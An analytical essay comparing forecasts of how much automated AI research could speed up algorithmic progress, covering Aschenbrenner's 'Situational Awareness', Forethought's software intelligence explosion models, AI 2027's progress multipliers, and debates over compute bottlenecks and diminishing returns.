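# Could automated AI research compress a decade of AI progress into a year?

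## What does it mean to compress a decade of AI progress into a year?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems do the work of improving AI, so that each generation speeds up the arrival of the next. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argued in *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, that once AI can do the job of an AI researcher, it could make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less.

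The "decade" here is an amount of progress, so it needs a unit. Other authors who write about fitting ten years of progress into one use different units, and their decade can be twice as large as his.

### Effective compute

Developers can improve a model by training it with more computing power ("compute") or by getting more out of the compute they have. The second approach is software progress, which many authors call algorithmic progress. It includes new algorithms, better training data and post-training, which is whatever developers do to a model after its main training run, such as teaching it to reason at length before it answers.

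Researchers combine hardware and software progress by converting software gains into compute. A new method that reaches the same capability with half the compute is equivalent to doubling the hardware. The combined measure, effective compute, is physical training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from software, according to a newsletter post from the research institute Epoch AI.

Suppose a company trains a model with 100 units of compute. Two years later it has 1,000 units, and its researchers have found methods that get the same results with a tenth of the compute. Its effective compute has grown from 100 units to 10,000. Researchers measure this growth in orders of magnitude (OOMs), where one OOM is a factor of ten. The company has gained two OOMs, one from hardware and one from software, or half an OOM a year from each. Those are about the rates that Aschenbrenner takes as the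 actual trend in his preceding chapter, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*. He expects further gains from "unhobbling", his term for changes that turn a chatbot into something more like an agent.

The conversion treats hardware and software as interchangeable, which is only roughly true. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a paper the Epoch AI post draws on, compares the Transformer, the design behind current language models, with the older LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 operations of training compute and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If much of software progress grows with training compute in this way, then part of the measured trend is a by-product of larger training runs, and the trend would slow if hardware stopped improving. Claims about a compressed decade concern software improving on roughly fixed hardware, so they would be affected by this slowdown.

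### Aschenbrenner's argument

Human researchers improve algorithmic efficiency by half an order of magnitude a year, which adds up to five orders of magnitude, or a factor of 100,000, in ten years. Aschenbrenner asks how quickly automated researchers could make the same improvement.

He first estimates how many of them there would be. By 2027 he expects the equivalent of tens of millions of Nvidia A100 chips, each costing about a dollar an hour. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model of the time, cost about $0.03 per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), so a dollar bought some 33,000 tokens. At that rate, the chips would produce around a trillion tokens an hour. He assumes that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour, based on the pace of an internal monologue. The chips would then be equivalent to nearly 200 million people working day and night, or 100 million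 if the companies keep half the chips for experiments.

Every number in that calculation is rough. He uses the price of a token as a stand-in for the cost of producing it, and he assumes that the cost per token of frontier models will stay roughly constant as the models improve. He says the exact figures don't matter much, and he seems right. Even if the estimate were a hundred times too high, there would still be a million automated researchers, compared with a few hundred people doing this work at a leading lab.

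Automated researchers might also be fast. Aschenbrenner uses the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt's estimate that a company can trade k³ parallel copies of a model for one copy running k² times as fast. With k = 5, it would replace 125 copies with one that runs 25 times as fast, losing four fifths of their total output but getting each answer much sooner. Aschenbrenner uses this trade to arrive at about a million researchers running at 100 times human speed, before they have found any algorithmic speed-ups.

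Going from a few hundred people to 100 million automated researchers is a rise of several hundred thousand-fold, which Aschenbrenner rounds to a million. He assumes research would go only ten times faster, mainly because researchers need compute to test their ideas and the automated ones would have no more of it than people would. If a million times the effort makes research ten times faster, then each tenfold increase in effort speeds it up by only 47% (10^(1/6) ≈ 1.47). Aschenbrenner calls the tenfold speedup "conservative if anything", but he does not derive it. It is his judgement of how much better a superhuman researcher could use the same compute, and most of the later dispute is about whether that judgement is sound.

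The rest is multiplication: ten times half an OOM a year is five OOMs in one year.

Aschenbrenner illustrates five OOMs with the gap between GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which could barely write a coherent paragraph, and GPT-4, released four years later. The size of the comparison is about right. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025) estimate that effective training compute grew by a factor of 10^5 to 10^6 between the two models. But most of that growth came from hardware. By their estimates, physical compute grew about 10,000-fold, while pre-training algorithms improved 5- to 50-fold and post-training perhaps added another factor of 20. Software therefore contributed two or three OOMs in four years, and in Aschenbrenner's scenario it would have to contribute all five in one year. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn against extrapolating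 performance over many OOMs from gains in hardware or software alone, since the inputs to training complement each other.

His headline timing was human-level AI in 2027 and superintelligence in 2028. He also gave a slower schedule, on the grounds that the last tenth of a researcher's job may be the hardest to automate:

- In 2026/27, AI that can almost replace an engineer, with blind spots elsewhere, speeds up the work by 1.5 to 2 times.
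- In 2027/28, AI automates more than 90% of research and progress runs at three times the old pace or more. People remain a bottleneck for the rest.
- In 2028/29, with automation complete, the pace reaches ten times or more.

At those multiples of the trend, software would gain up to one order of magnitude in 2026/27, about 1.5 in 2027/28 and five in 2028/29. Only in the last of these years would a decade of progress be compressed into one. Overall, Aschenbrenner expected the move from fully automated researchers to vastly superhuman systems to take a year, at most a few years, and possibly just a few months.

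### Whose decade?

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), written for the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden ask a similar question with a bigger unit. Their unit is a year of *total* AI progress at the recent pace, with hardware and software both growing, and they ask how many of these software alone could deliver in one year. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so ten years of total progress is ten orders of magnitude. They attribute half of recent progress to software, so those ten years equal twenty years of software progress.

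They think there is about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten such years into one, and about a 60% chance of compressing more than three. Aschenbrenner's decade of progress, five OOMs, is only five years on their scale, so their odds of compressing it into one year must lie between about 20% and 60%.

The size of a decade of software progress also depends on the unit. Davidson and Houlden assume that training efficiency has recently doubled every six months, meaning that the compute needed to reach a given capability has halved in that time. Their simulation instead measures software in parallel labour, where an improvement counts as a doubling if it helps research as much as running twice as many copies of the AI would. In that unit, software doubles every three months. Ten years of the same progress is therefore 20 doublings in training efficiency (a factor of about a million) or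 40 in parallel labour (about a trillion). A reader who carries a doubling time from one paper to another without checking the unit can easily get the number of doublings wrong by a factor of two.

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario that describes an intelligence explosion month by month, draws on estimates in another kind of year, a year of work by human researchers with no help from AI, a fixed headcount and a fixed supply of hardware. In the supporting *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) give a median of 4 such years to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher, though they see a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder will already be a superhuman researcher. Their median is another 19 years to an AI researcher vastly better than any person, and 95 more to an AI that is much better than the best human at every cognitive task. They then divide these times by a progress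 multiplier, the factor by which AI help speeds up software work, which shortens the whole sequence to about one calendar year.

The medians add up to 118 human-only years, which represent far less progress than twelve of Aschenbrenner's decades. Headcount and hardware have both grown quickly in recent years. Without that growth, and once the easy improvements run out, a year of human work yields much less progress than a year on the recent trend. In a conversion they describe as very rough, Davidson and Houlden put the first 23 human-only years at about six years of total progress, and suppose that the remaining 95 might amount to another four. The forecast itself is hardly more certain. For the last gap, Kokotajlo and Lifland give an 80% interval from 2.4 years to a million years.

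With half an OOM a year from software and half from hardware, the measures compare like this:

| Measure | What a year counts | OOMs of effective compute | Years of software progress | Years of total progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, 10 years | Software progress on trend | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Davidson and Houlden, 10 years | Hardware and software progress on trend | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland, first 23 years | Software work by a fixed human staff on fixed hardware | about 6 | about 12 | about 6 |
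| Kokotajlo and Lifland, all 118 years | The same | about 10 | about 20 | about 10 |

All of this depends on the figure of half an OOM a year, which is uncertain. The Epoch AI post gives a best guess of about tenfold a year for software progress, including post-training, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times. That is twice as fast in OOMs, so ten years of software progress would be ten OOMs, with a range of three to seventeen. If the trend is that fast, compressing a decade into a year still requires a tenfold speed-up, but far more must be left to discover. Expecting better software to raise efficiency by a factor of ten billion is a much stronger assumption than expecting a factor of 100,000.

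### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse think it likely that AI will drive a century's worth of technological progress in ten years. Their speed-up is tenfold, like Aschenbrenner's, but it lasts a decade instead of a year and covers technology as a whole, not just AI software. In economic terms, they take the normal pace to be 1.25% annual growth in total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given inputs. A century of growth at that rate multiplies productivity by about three and a half.

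MacAskill and Moorhouse base their case on the gap between the growth rates of AI and human research effort. Training compute has grown about 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency about threefold, so effective training compute grows more than tenfold. They argue that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of ability falls at about the same rate. As evidence, they compare GPT-3.5, which cost $20 per million tokens in late 2022, with a better model that, less than three years later, cost about $0.04. The stock of chips available for running models also grows about 2.5-fold a year. Together, these trends mean the world could run 25 times as many AI workers of a given ability each year as the year before. Human research effort grows by 4% a year at most. Dividing 2,400% growth by 4% gives their figure of "600 times faster".

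While AI does only a sliver of the world's research, even a 25-fold increase in its contribution adds little to the total. They start the argument at parity, the point where AI contributes as much research effort as people do, and expect it within two decades, perhaps much sooner. From then on, total research effort grows at the same rate as AI research effort.

One estimate of the research effort needed to fit a century of technological progress into a decade uses a standard model from growth economics. In this model, the growth rate of technology is proportional to S^0.75 × A^−2.4, where S is research effort and A is the level of technology already reached. The 0.75 allows for researchers duplicating one another's work, and the −2.4 for ideas getting harder to find. Multiplying the pace by ten at once requires effort to jump by 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5-fold. To hold that pace for ten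 years, effort must then grow by 40% a year, which multiplies it by another 29, for a total increase of roughly 600-fold.

Their conservative scenario easily passes this threshold. It assumes no software feedback loop, meaning no acceleration from AI improving AI, and no growth in the size of training runs. Algorithms still get 2.5 times more efficient each year, and the chips for running models still double. Together these give fivefold growth a year and a ten-million-fold increase over the decade, which in the model is enough for more than 300 years of ordinary progress. (At one point they write "ten billion-fold" for this scenario, but their inputs multiply to ten million.) They therefore think the conclusion holds even without an intelligence explosion in software, which they give only a roughly even chance. They concede that scaling might bring diminishing returns, apart from any physical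 limits. In a still more conservative case, where algorithms stopped improving altogether, ten doublings of the chips would give a 1,000-fold increase in effort, just over the threshold.

Barely meeting the requirement is not very reassuring, however, because the model counts only thinking. Research also takes laboratories, pilot plants, and experiments that nobody can hurry, such as drug trials in people. This is the weak point of the inference. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that a century's worth of progress overall doesn't require every field to speed up, that simulation can replace some experiments, and that abundant AI labour could greatly improve the design of those that remain. To estimate how much physical limits would slow progress, they give cognitive work a 70% weight in research, roughly its share of R&D spending, and hold everything physical constant. This raises the requirement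 from about 600-fold to about 7,000-fold. They allow for 10,000-fold, which is still a thousand times less than the conservative scenario provides.

That calculation assumes that more thinking can always make up for missing experiments, though at a worsening rate. In a footnote credited to the economist Phil Trammell, they consider a harsher assumption: as researchers multiply, they run out of tasks to do in parallel and increasingly have to wait for one experiment to finish before starting the next. Progress then rises only with the logarithm of effort. A ten-million-fold increase in effort lifts productivity growth from 1.5% a year to 19.6%, where a century of progress in a decade needs 15%, and they admit that the case "no longer seems clear". But effort reaches that level only at the end of the decade. Averaged over the ten years, the same formula gives growth of about 11% a year, or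 some seventy years of progress, even before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. So the claim can absorb errors of several orders of magnitude in the amount of AI labour, but it depends heavily on how well thinking substitutes for experiments.

AI research avoids most of the physical obstacles because it needs no wet labs or patients. This is why Aschenbrenner expects it to speed up before other fields. But it still needs experiments, which require compute.

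## How much faster could research go if computing power stays fixed?

Two later works combine narrower estimates to derive a figure like Aschenbrenner's tenfold speed-up. They reach similar results, partly because they rely on the same few surveys.

### AI 2027's multipliers

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated a progress multiplier for each of the four milestones in *AI 2027*. (They published a revised model at the end of 2025.)

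| Milestone | What the AI can do | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Does the coding side of AI research as well as the company's best coder and 30 times faster, with 30 agents per human researcher | 5 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Does the same for the whole research job | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Surpasses the best human researcher by twice the gap between the company's best and its median | 250 |
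| Artificial superintelligence | Is vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task | 2,000 |

They suppose that the superhuman coder's speed, numbers and skill would make coding about 100 times faster. Research as a whole would speed up only fivefold, because researchers also have to choose what to test, wait for experiments to run and interpret the results, and faster coding does little for those steps. If coding took up half of a project's time, making it instantaneous would only double the pace.

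The rest of the gain has to come from using cheap coding labour to get more out of the chips. Kokotajlo and Lifland multiply five guesses:

- Companies now spread their chips over several teams, since a single team would leave them idle while it wrote code. With near-instant coding, the most promising project could use all the chips for a while (1.5 to 3 times faster).
- Researchers could put more effort into making experiments smaller (1.2 to 2).
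- AI coders could catch bugs before a run and stop failed runs early (1.2 to 2).
- Each experiment could test more variables at once (1.1 to 1.5).
- Copies of one AI would share blind spots, which would cost something (0.8 to 1).

The product is about 5.8, and they settle on 5.

A common objection to high multipliers is based on Amdahl's law, the rule that the steps you can't speed up limit the speed of the whole. If one task takes 10% of researchers' time and AI can't help with it, research can't go more than ten times faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland answer that this assumes researchers get the same value from each step as before. An AI that picked experiments twice as informative would double progress even if every experiment took just as long as before. That seems right, but it means the higher multipliers depend on how much better than people an AI could be at choosing experiments.

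For the superhuman researcher, Kokotajlo and Lifland try three methods. The first, continuing the itemised list, gives a speedup of 417 times, which they reject because it "feels too high". The second starts from a staff that thinks 30 times faster and so has a thirtieth of the compute per hour of thought. In an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, the median answer was that they would work at 60% of their normal speed with a tenth of the compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland lower this to 40%, because frontier research depends more on compute, and extrapolate to 22% for a thirtieth. Thirty times 22% is about 7. They multiply by 3 for having 30 times as many researchers and by 2.5 for making them all as good as the best, then take off about half for lost diversity, which leaves a speedup of 26 times.

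The third method uses a survey in which five current or former employees of frontier AI companies estimated how much faster AI progress would go if everyone at their company had 30 AI copies working at 30 times the speed. Their estimates averaged about 5 times. Doubling that, because software accounts for only half of progress, and multiplying by 2.5 for quality gives 24. The forecast of 25 is based on the agreement between the second and third methods.

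The agreement is less reassuring because it depends on the downward adjustment from 60% to 40%. Without that adjustment, the same extrapolation would give about 14 instead of 7, and about 50 instead of 26.

The multipliers of 250 and 2,000 have even less evidence behind them. Eight of the authors' friends who work or worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind estimated how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. Their median answer was 6.25 times, including 3.25 times from better "research taste", the ability to choose and interpret experiments. Two more jumps of 3.25 multiply the pace by about ten to reach 250, and a further factor of eight gives 2,000. No one has observed a researcher two such jumps above the best. Compressing Aschenbrenner's decade into a year needs a multiplier of only ten, so the conclusion here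 doesn't depend on those two figures.

### Davidson and Houlden's range

Davidson and Houlden use the term ASARA for AI that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally able systems, each thinking 30 times faster. This would supply 900 times the cognitive labour but no greater ability, so ASARA is weaker than AI 2027's superhuman researcher and perhaps closer to its superhuman coder. They estimate that ASARA would initially speed up software progress by a factor of between 2 and 32, with a median of 8.

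They compare several estimates. The five-person survey gives a tenfold speed-up in software when respondents estimate the total, and 28-fold when they estimate each source of gain separately. The poll about working with less compute gives 21, which is the product of Kokotajlo and Lifland's first two steps (7 × 3). The comparison also lists AI 2027's forecasts as 5 for the coder and 417 for the researcher. The 417 is a mistake, or at least misleading, because Kokotajlo and Lifland discarded that result in favour of 25.

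Itemised estimates are higher than direct ones in both works, probably because the items overlap, so savings from avoiding the same wasted experiment can be counted twice. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured a similar gap for training methods in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Multiplying the gains from individual improvements predicted a 21.7-fold gain in efficiency, but the improvements together produced a 7.9-fold gain.

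Davidson and Houlden's last estimate comes from a formula in which the pace of progress is proportional to the square root of cognitive labour times the square root of compute. With compute fixed, thinking 30 times faster speeds up research by a factor of 30^0.5, or 5.5. Having 30 times as many researchers helps less, because they get in one another's way, so the exponent shrinks to 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 and the gain to a factor of 2.8. Multiplying the two gains gives a total speed-up of about 15 times.

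Most of these estimates are above their median of 8. They chose a lower number because weaker AI systems would have found many easy improvements before ASARA arrived. Their distribution spreads probability evenly over the logarithm of the speed-up, which implies a 42% chance that the speed-up is at least tenfold. How much progress follows also depends on how quickly research gets harder, which they simulate separately.

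### The compute bottleneck

The square-root formula sets no limit on how fast progress can go on the same chips, given enough researchers. Sceptics doubt this because researchers eventually have to run experiments, which need computing power.

Economists describe such limits with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input replaces another. Tom Davidson sets out the objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using a standard production function:

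Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is experiment compute, L is cognitive labour and α is the weight on compute. Y, K and L all start at 1. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows. With compute fixed, Y therefore approaches a ceiling of α^(1/ρ). At σ = 1 the formula becomes the one Davidson and Houlden use, and the ceiling disappears.

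Researchers at Epoch AI cited an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in US manufacturing. They argued that an elasticity this low would end a software intelligence explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold, but they knew of no good estimate for AI research.

With equal weights (α = 0.5), the ceiling is 2^(σ/(1 − σ)). At σ = 0.7 that is 2^2.33, or about 5. Davidson rounds the same elasticity to ρ = −0.4 and gets nearly 6. The table applies the formula to other values as an illustration, and none of these authors published it.

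| Cognitive labour | σ = 0.7 | σ = 0.77 | σ = 0.83 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 900 times (as with ASARA) | 4.5 | 6.7 | 10 | 30 |
| 1 million times | 5.0 | 9.6 | 22 | 1,000 |
| Unlimited | 5.0 | 10.2 | 29 | No ceiling |

A tenfold speed-up needs σ above roughly 0.77 even with unlimited labour, and above about 0.83 with ASARA's 900-fold increase in labour. Davidson and Houlden use a bigger unit, years of *total* progress. Fitting ten of those years into one requires a twentyfold speed-up in software, which needs σ above 0.81 even with unlimited labour. Aschenbrenner's guess that a million times the effort would yield ten times the progress corresponds to a σ of about 0.77. He was therefore already assuming a severe compute bottleneck, only slightly less restrictive than the one in manufacturing.

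The result is also very sensitive to α, the weight on compute. At σ = 0.7, the ceiling is about 17 if α is 0.3 but only 2.3 if α is 0.7. We can't use this argument to rule a tenfold speed-up in or out unless somebody measures both parameters for AI research.

### Is the elasticity really that low?

Davidson reports that economic estimates of ρ run from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the ceiling on the speed-up between about 2 and 100 times. He thinks ρ for AI research is near the top of the estimated range or above it, between −0.2 and 0 (σ between 0.83 and 1).

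Davidson argues, in part, that the economic estimates are a poor guide. They often come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, while an intelligence explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of adding workers, whereas AI researchers could become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. Estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, perhaps because firms need time to reorganise production around a newly abundant input. He expects that fast-thinking AI could do this in days or weeks.

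He also argues that a ceiling below 10 is implausible, and one below 30 doubtful, given all the ways unlimited researchers could improve experiments. This argument is weaker because it rests on his direct judgement of how high the ceiling is, which is the point in dispute. He acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling.

Davidson's best argument is that research needs experiments, and compute matters only because it is used to run them. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability, so the number of experiments can grow even if computing power doesn't. A sceptic can reply that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs matter, and those get bigger as the frontier advances. Davidson answers that the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen over the past ten years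 without slowing progress. That may be true worldwide, but a leading company could have kept its own number steady by buying a larger share of the chips.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues against a low σ from the history of the field. Since 2012, the compute available for AI experiments has grown by around eight orders of magnitude, and the number of people doing frontier research by perhaps three or four. If compute and labour were poor substitutes, the shortage of researchers should by now limit progress so much that extra chips would be of almost no use. Companies should also be spending a shrinking share of their budgets on compute as it gets cheaper, and they plainly aren't. Davidson found this convincing against the simple version of the objection, but less so against the version about near-frontier experiments, because the number of those experiments has not grown in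 the same way.

Forethought's note puts the chance of gaining at least five orders of magnitude in under a year, without more hardware, at 10–40%. Aschenbrenner equates a gain of that size with a decade of progress. Its author thus thinks this outcome is less likely than not, even while rejecting the bottleneck objection.

### What the companies' spending shows

Greenblatt's ratios alone can't settle the matter, because compute has become far cheaper relative to labour and companies would have bought more of it per researcher even if σ were fairly low. The answer depends on how strongly companies responded to the change in price. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one firm in one year.

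They assume that each company buys the cheapest mix of researchers and research compute for the work it wants done. If a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute goes with a 2% rise in compute per researcher, σ is 2. They estimate that σ is 2.58, which would make researchers and compute easy substitutes and remove the ceiling.

They then replace compute with the number of frontier-sized experiments it could run, and the estimate of σ drops to −0.10. σ can't be negative in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers doesn't help without more experiments.

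The two versions get different results from the same history because they use different prices. The first uses the price of a unit of compute, which fell sharply relative to wages. Companies bought so much more compute that its share of their spending rose, as you would expect if compute and labor are substitutes. The second uses the price of a frontier experiment, which rose because training runs kept growing. Companies spent a rising share on those experiments, as buyers do when they can't do without something. Better algorithms don't help in the second version either, because they make training compute and research compute go further by the same proportion.

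The data aren't good enough to choose between the two. The authors had no series for research compute, so they applied a ratio from a report on OpenAI, which said the company spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, to every company in every year. This makes the number of frontier experiments constant by assumption. The second regression also controls for training compute, which is then always three times the research compute it is meant to explain, so its nearly perfect fit is no evidence that it is right. Headcounts include staff who do no research, and many of the wage figures come from job postings and salary websites.

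Whitfill and Wu report that their results hold up qualitatively when they change the sample or the inputs. However, one alternative way of pricing compute lowers the first estimate from 2.58, which implies substitutes, to 0.89, which implies complements. With equal weights, 0.89 would still allow research to go hundreds of times faster. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill call the debate's data and assumptions shakier than most people realise.

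### Can small experiments do the job?

Both versions of the compute objection raise the practical question of how much a researcher can learn without a frontier-sized run. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner argues that a researcher can learn a great deal. Researchers usually test ideas at small scale and extrapolate, and the original Transformer needed only eight GPUs for a few days. He expects that by the time AI automates research, a GPT-4-sized run will count as small, and one training cluster will have enough compute for 100,000 of them a year.

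Aschenbrenner also expects automated researchers to waste far less compute. Colleagues at AI labs told him that avoiding bugs, getting things right first time and running only the most informative experiments would cut the compute most projects need by a factor of 3 to 10. If compute is the bottleneck, a tenfold saving would make research ten times faster. Better intuition could save compute too. An intern at a frontier lab described proposing experiment after experiment to a senior researcher, who could usually predict the result without running it. Aschenbrenner thinks AI systems could learn to do this far better than people by training on the outcomes of millions of experiments. These are plausible sources of a large gain, but his evidence for their size is conversation with colleagues.

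Gundlach and colleagues give some reason to doubt that small experiments are enough. Earlier work had estimated that algorithms for training language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When Gundlach's team removed improvements one at a time from a small Transformer, they found that most had raised efficiency by less than a factor of two, and all of them together by less than a factor of ten. They could account for a 3,360-fold gain by 2023, and 88% of it (on a logarithmic scale) came from two changes that help more as compute grows. The move from LSTMs to Transformers gave a 352-fold gain at the scale of 2023, and the "Chinchilla" rule for balancing model size against training data gave a further 3.7-fold gain.

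If progress continues to work this way, fixed compute would slow the trend and could lead researchers to overlook new methods that look unimpressive in small tests. Josephson similarly concludes in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the improvements that help most at scale take the most compute to find and validate.

But small experiments would have helped with only one of the two big changes. The Transformer already beat the LSTM in small comparisons, so they would have identified it as the better design, though not shown its full value. The Chinchilla rule corrected an earlier rule that researchers had got wrong partly because their models were too small. The figures are also extrapolated from models with at most 29 million parameters, and they leave out post-training, where Aschenbrenner expects some of the gains that need the least compute.

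He says the most compelling counterargument he has heard came from his friend James Bradbury. Tens of thousands of academics work on machine learning, while perhaps a thousand people work on algorithms at the leading labs, yet the labs produce most of the progress at the frontier. If research effort mattered so much, the academics should contribute more, and Bradbury argues that they don't because they lack compute.

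Aschenbrenner responds that academics of comparable quality probably number in the thousands, and that until recently most of them didn't work on language models. Those who did had no access to the labs' accumulated knowledge, so they often compared their ideas with badly tuned baselines. Automated researchers would work inside the labs and wouldn't have these problems. He adds that Google DeepMind is rumoured to have much more compute for experiments than OpenAI, yet isn't far ahead.

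His answers show that academia is a poor test, because academics lack several things besides compute. They leave open whether a lab with a million times as many researchers and the same chips would do much better, and no lab has been in that position.

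## Would the speed-up last long enough to cover ten years?

A tenfold speed-up delivers a decade of software progress in a year only if it lasts the whole year. Once AI does the research, each improvement speeds up the work by giving the company more AI researchers, or better ones. But each improvement also uses up one of the easier discoveries, so the next one takes more effort. Davidson and Houlden built a model to estimate which effect is stronger, and for how long.

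### The feedback loop

They hold computing power constant from the day ASARA starts work, and assume that nobody pauses to check or regulate what it does. Leaving out the constants, the model has three lines:

Growth rate of S = R^λ × S^(−β)

R = L^α × C^(1−α)

L = S

S is the level of software, R is research input, L is cognitive labour and C is experiment compute. The last line is the feedback loop, in which doubling the level of software doubles the cognitive labour. The weight on labour, α, is 0.5 in their median estimate. The parameter λ (0.6) accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work, and β (0.25) accounts for ideas getting harder to find.

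With C fixed, the growth rate of software is proportional to S^(λα − β). At the median values, the exponent is 0.3 − 0.25 = 0.05, so growth speeds up very slightly as software improves. The exponent is positive exactly when r = λα/β is above 1. Here r is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

The threshold is 1 because, at that value, doubling software doubles the labour but the next doubling needs twice as much effort, so it takes as long as the last. If r is higher, the next doubling needs less than twice the effort and comes sooner. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, compare this acceleration to the history of human population, which took 1,100 years to double from 200 million in the year 0, but only 40 years to double from 3.2 billion in 1960. More people meant more farmers and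 more people inventing better ways to farm.

In the model, each doubling time follows from the one before:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

Here p = λα = 0.3, which measures how much the pace rises when the number of researchers doubles. Software can't improve forever on the same chips, so Davidson and Houlden also lower r by a fixed amount after each doubling, until it reaches zero at the effective limits. They admit this assumption could be badly wrong in either direction, since returns might collapse long before the limits or hold up until software is within a factor of ten of them.

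### How good are the returns to software research?

Their estimate of r starts from Epoch AI's data on computer vision, where training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of cumulative research effort. They then adjust it five times:

- Up to 2.8, because better training efficiency lets a company train a smarter AI on the same chips, which they judge to be worth more than extra copies of the old one.
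- Up to 4, because the computer-vision data leave out post-training.
- Down to 3, because experiment compute was growing during those years and deserves some of the credit.
- Down to 1.7, because researchers kept getting larger hardware, and each new scale came with easy improvements that nobody had looked for yet. OpenAI avoided part of this effect by tracking the compute needed for a fixed level of image recognition. It found a doubling time of 16 months, where Epoch AI had found 9, and 3 × 9/16 is about 1.7.
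- Down to 1.2, because AI systems weaker than ASARA will already have found many of the easy improvements.

The final estimate is close to the initial one, but only because large corrections cancel out. Davidson and Houlden allow for an error of a factor of three in either direction, which gives a range of 0.4 to 3.6 and a roughly 60% chance that progress accelerates at first.

The first correction is the most speculative, since it converts smarter AI into an equivalent number of copies. As a check, they also estimate r for running costs alone, ignoring any gain in ability. They lower the 1.4 to about 1, because better training efficiency doesn't cut running costs by as much. They then raise it to between 1 and 2 to account for techniques such as distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one. So r could exceed 1 even without the conversion, though not by much.

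Evidence from other kinds of software is mixed. Davidson and colleagues list r values of 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for problem solvers. They give an overall range of 0.5 to 2 and put the chance of acceleration at about 50%. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), reach a similar view by comparing how fast software improves with how fast research effort has grown. They think the efficiency of language models doubles about every six months, and that this probably outpaces the growth in effort needed to achieve it.

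Eth and Davidson also cite a less encouraging survey of algorithms in general. On large problems, nearly half of the classes of algorithm had barely improved in several decades, while about a quarter had doubled in efficiency more than once a year. Language models have so far improved like the fast group, but they may not continue to.

Aschenbrenner has a simpler reply to the objection that ideas get harder to find. At half an order of magnitude a year, algorithms improve 100-fold in four years. Research effort at a leading lab grew perhaps tenfold in that time. A 100-fold gain from ten times the effort implies an r of 2, which is enough for acceleration.

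His calculation attributes all progress to human effort, including the part that came from growing compute. Davidson and Houlden's two corrections for compute, which lower r from 4 to 1.7, would cut his estimate of 2 to about 0.85. Their upward corrections would raise it back above 1. So the case for acceleration depends heavily on how much smarter AI helps research, which nobody has measured well. Ho and Whitfill find that existing estimates for vision, reinforcement learning and language models all leave a substantial probability that r is above 1, but they think the data are weak and the models behind the estimates are misspecified.

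### How far away are the limits?

Even a high r won't make the speed-up last if software is nearly as good as it can get. Davidson and Houlden estimate how much software can still improve in two steps, using the human brain as a halfway mark.

They assume that the brain does the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second, or about 10^24 over 30 years of learning. If a company trains ASARA with 10^28 operations, its training is some 10,000 times less efficient than a person's. They allow two to six orders of magnitude for this gap.

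The second step is to ask how much better than a brain a learning system could be, and here they mostly guess:

| Possible gain over human learning | Factor |
|---|---|
| Much more data for a brain-sized network | 10 to 100,000 |
| Studying only relevant material | 3 to 10 |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 |
| Combining the best of human variation | 3 to 10 |
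| A better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 |
| Better coordination between copies | 3 to 10 |

Only the first row is backed by much calculation. By the Chinchilla rule, a model should be trained on about 20 pieces of data per parameter. The brain has around 10^14 synapses but takes in only about 10^9 pieces of data in 30 years, if it gets one a second. A network with a ratio closer to the rule's could match the brain with four or five orders of magnitude less compute, provided the rule applies to brains at all.

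Multiplying the low ends of the estimates gives a gain of about four orders of magnitude, and multiplying the high ends gives 14. The paper lowers the high end to 10 because 14 seems extreme and some of the gains may overlap. Adding the gap between ASARA and the brain puts the effective limits 6 to 16 orders of magnitude away from ASARA.

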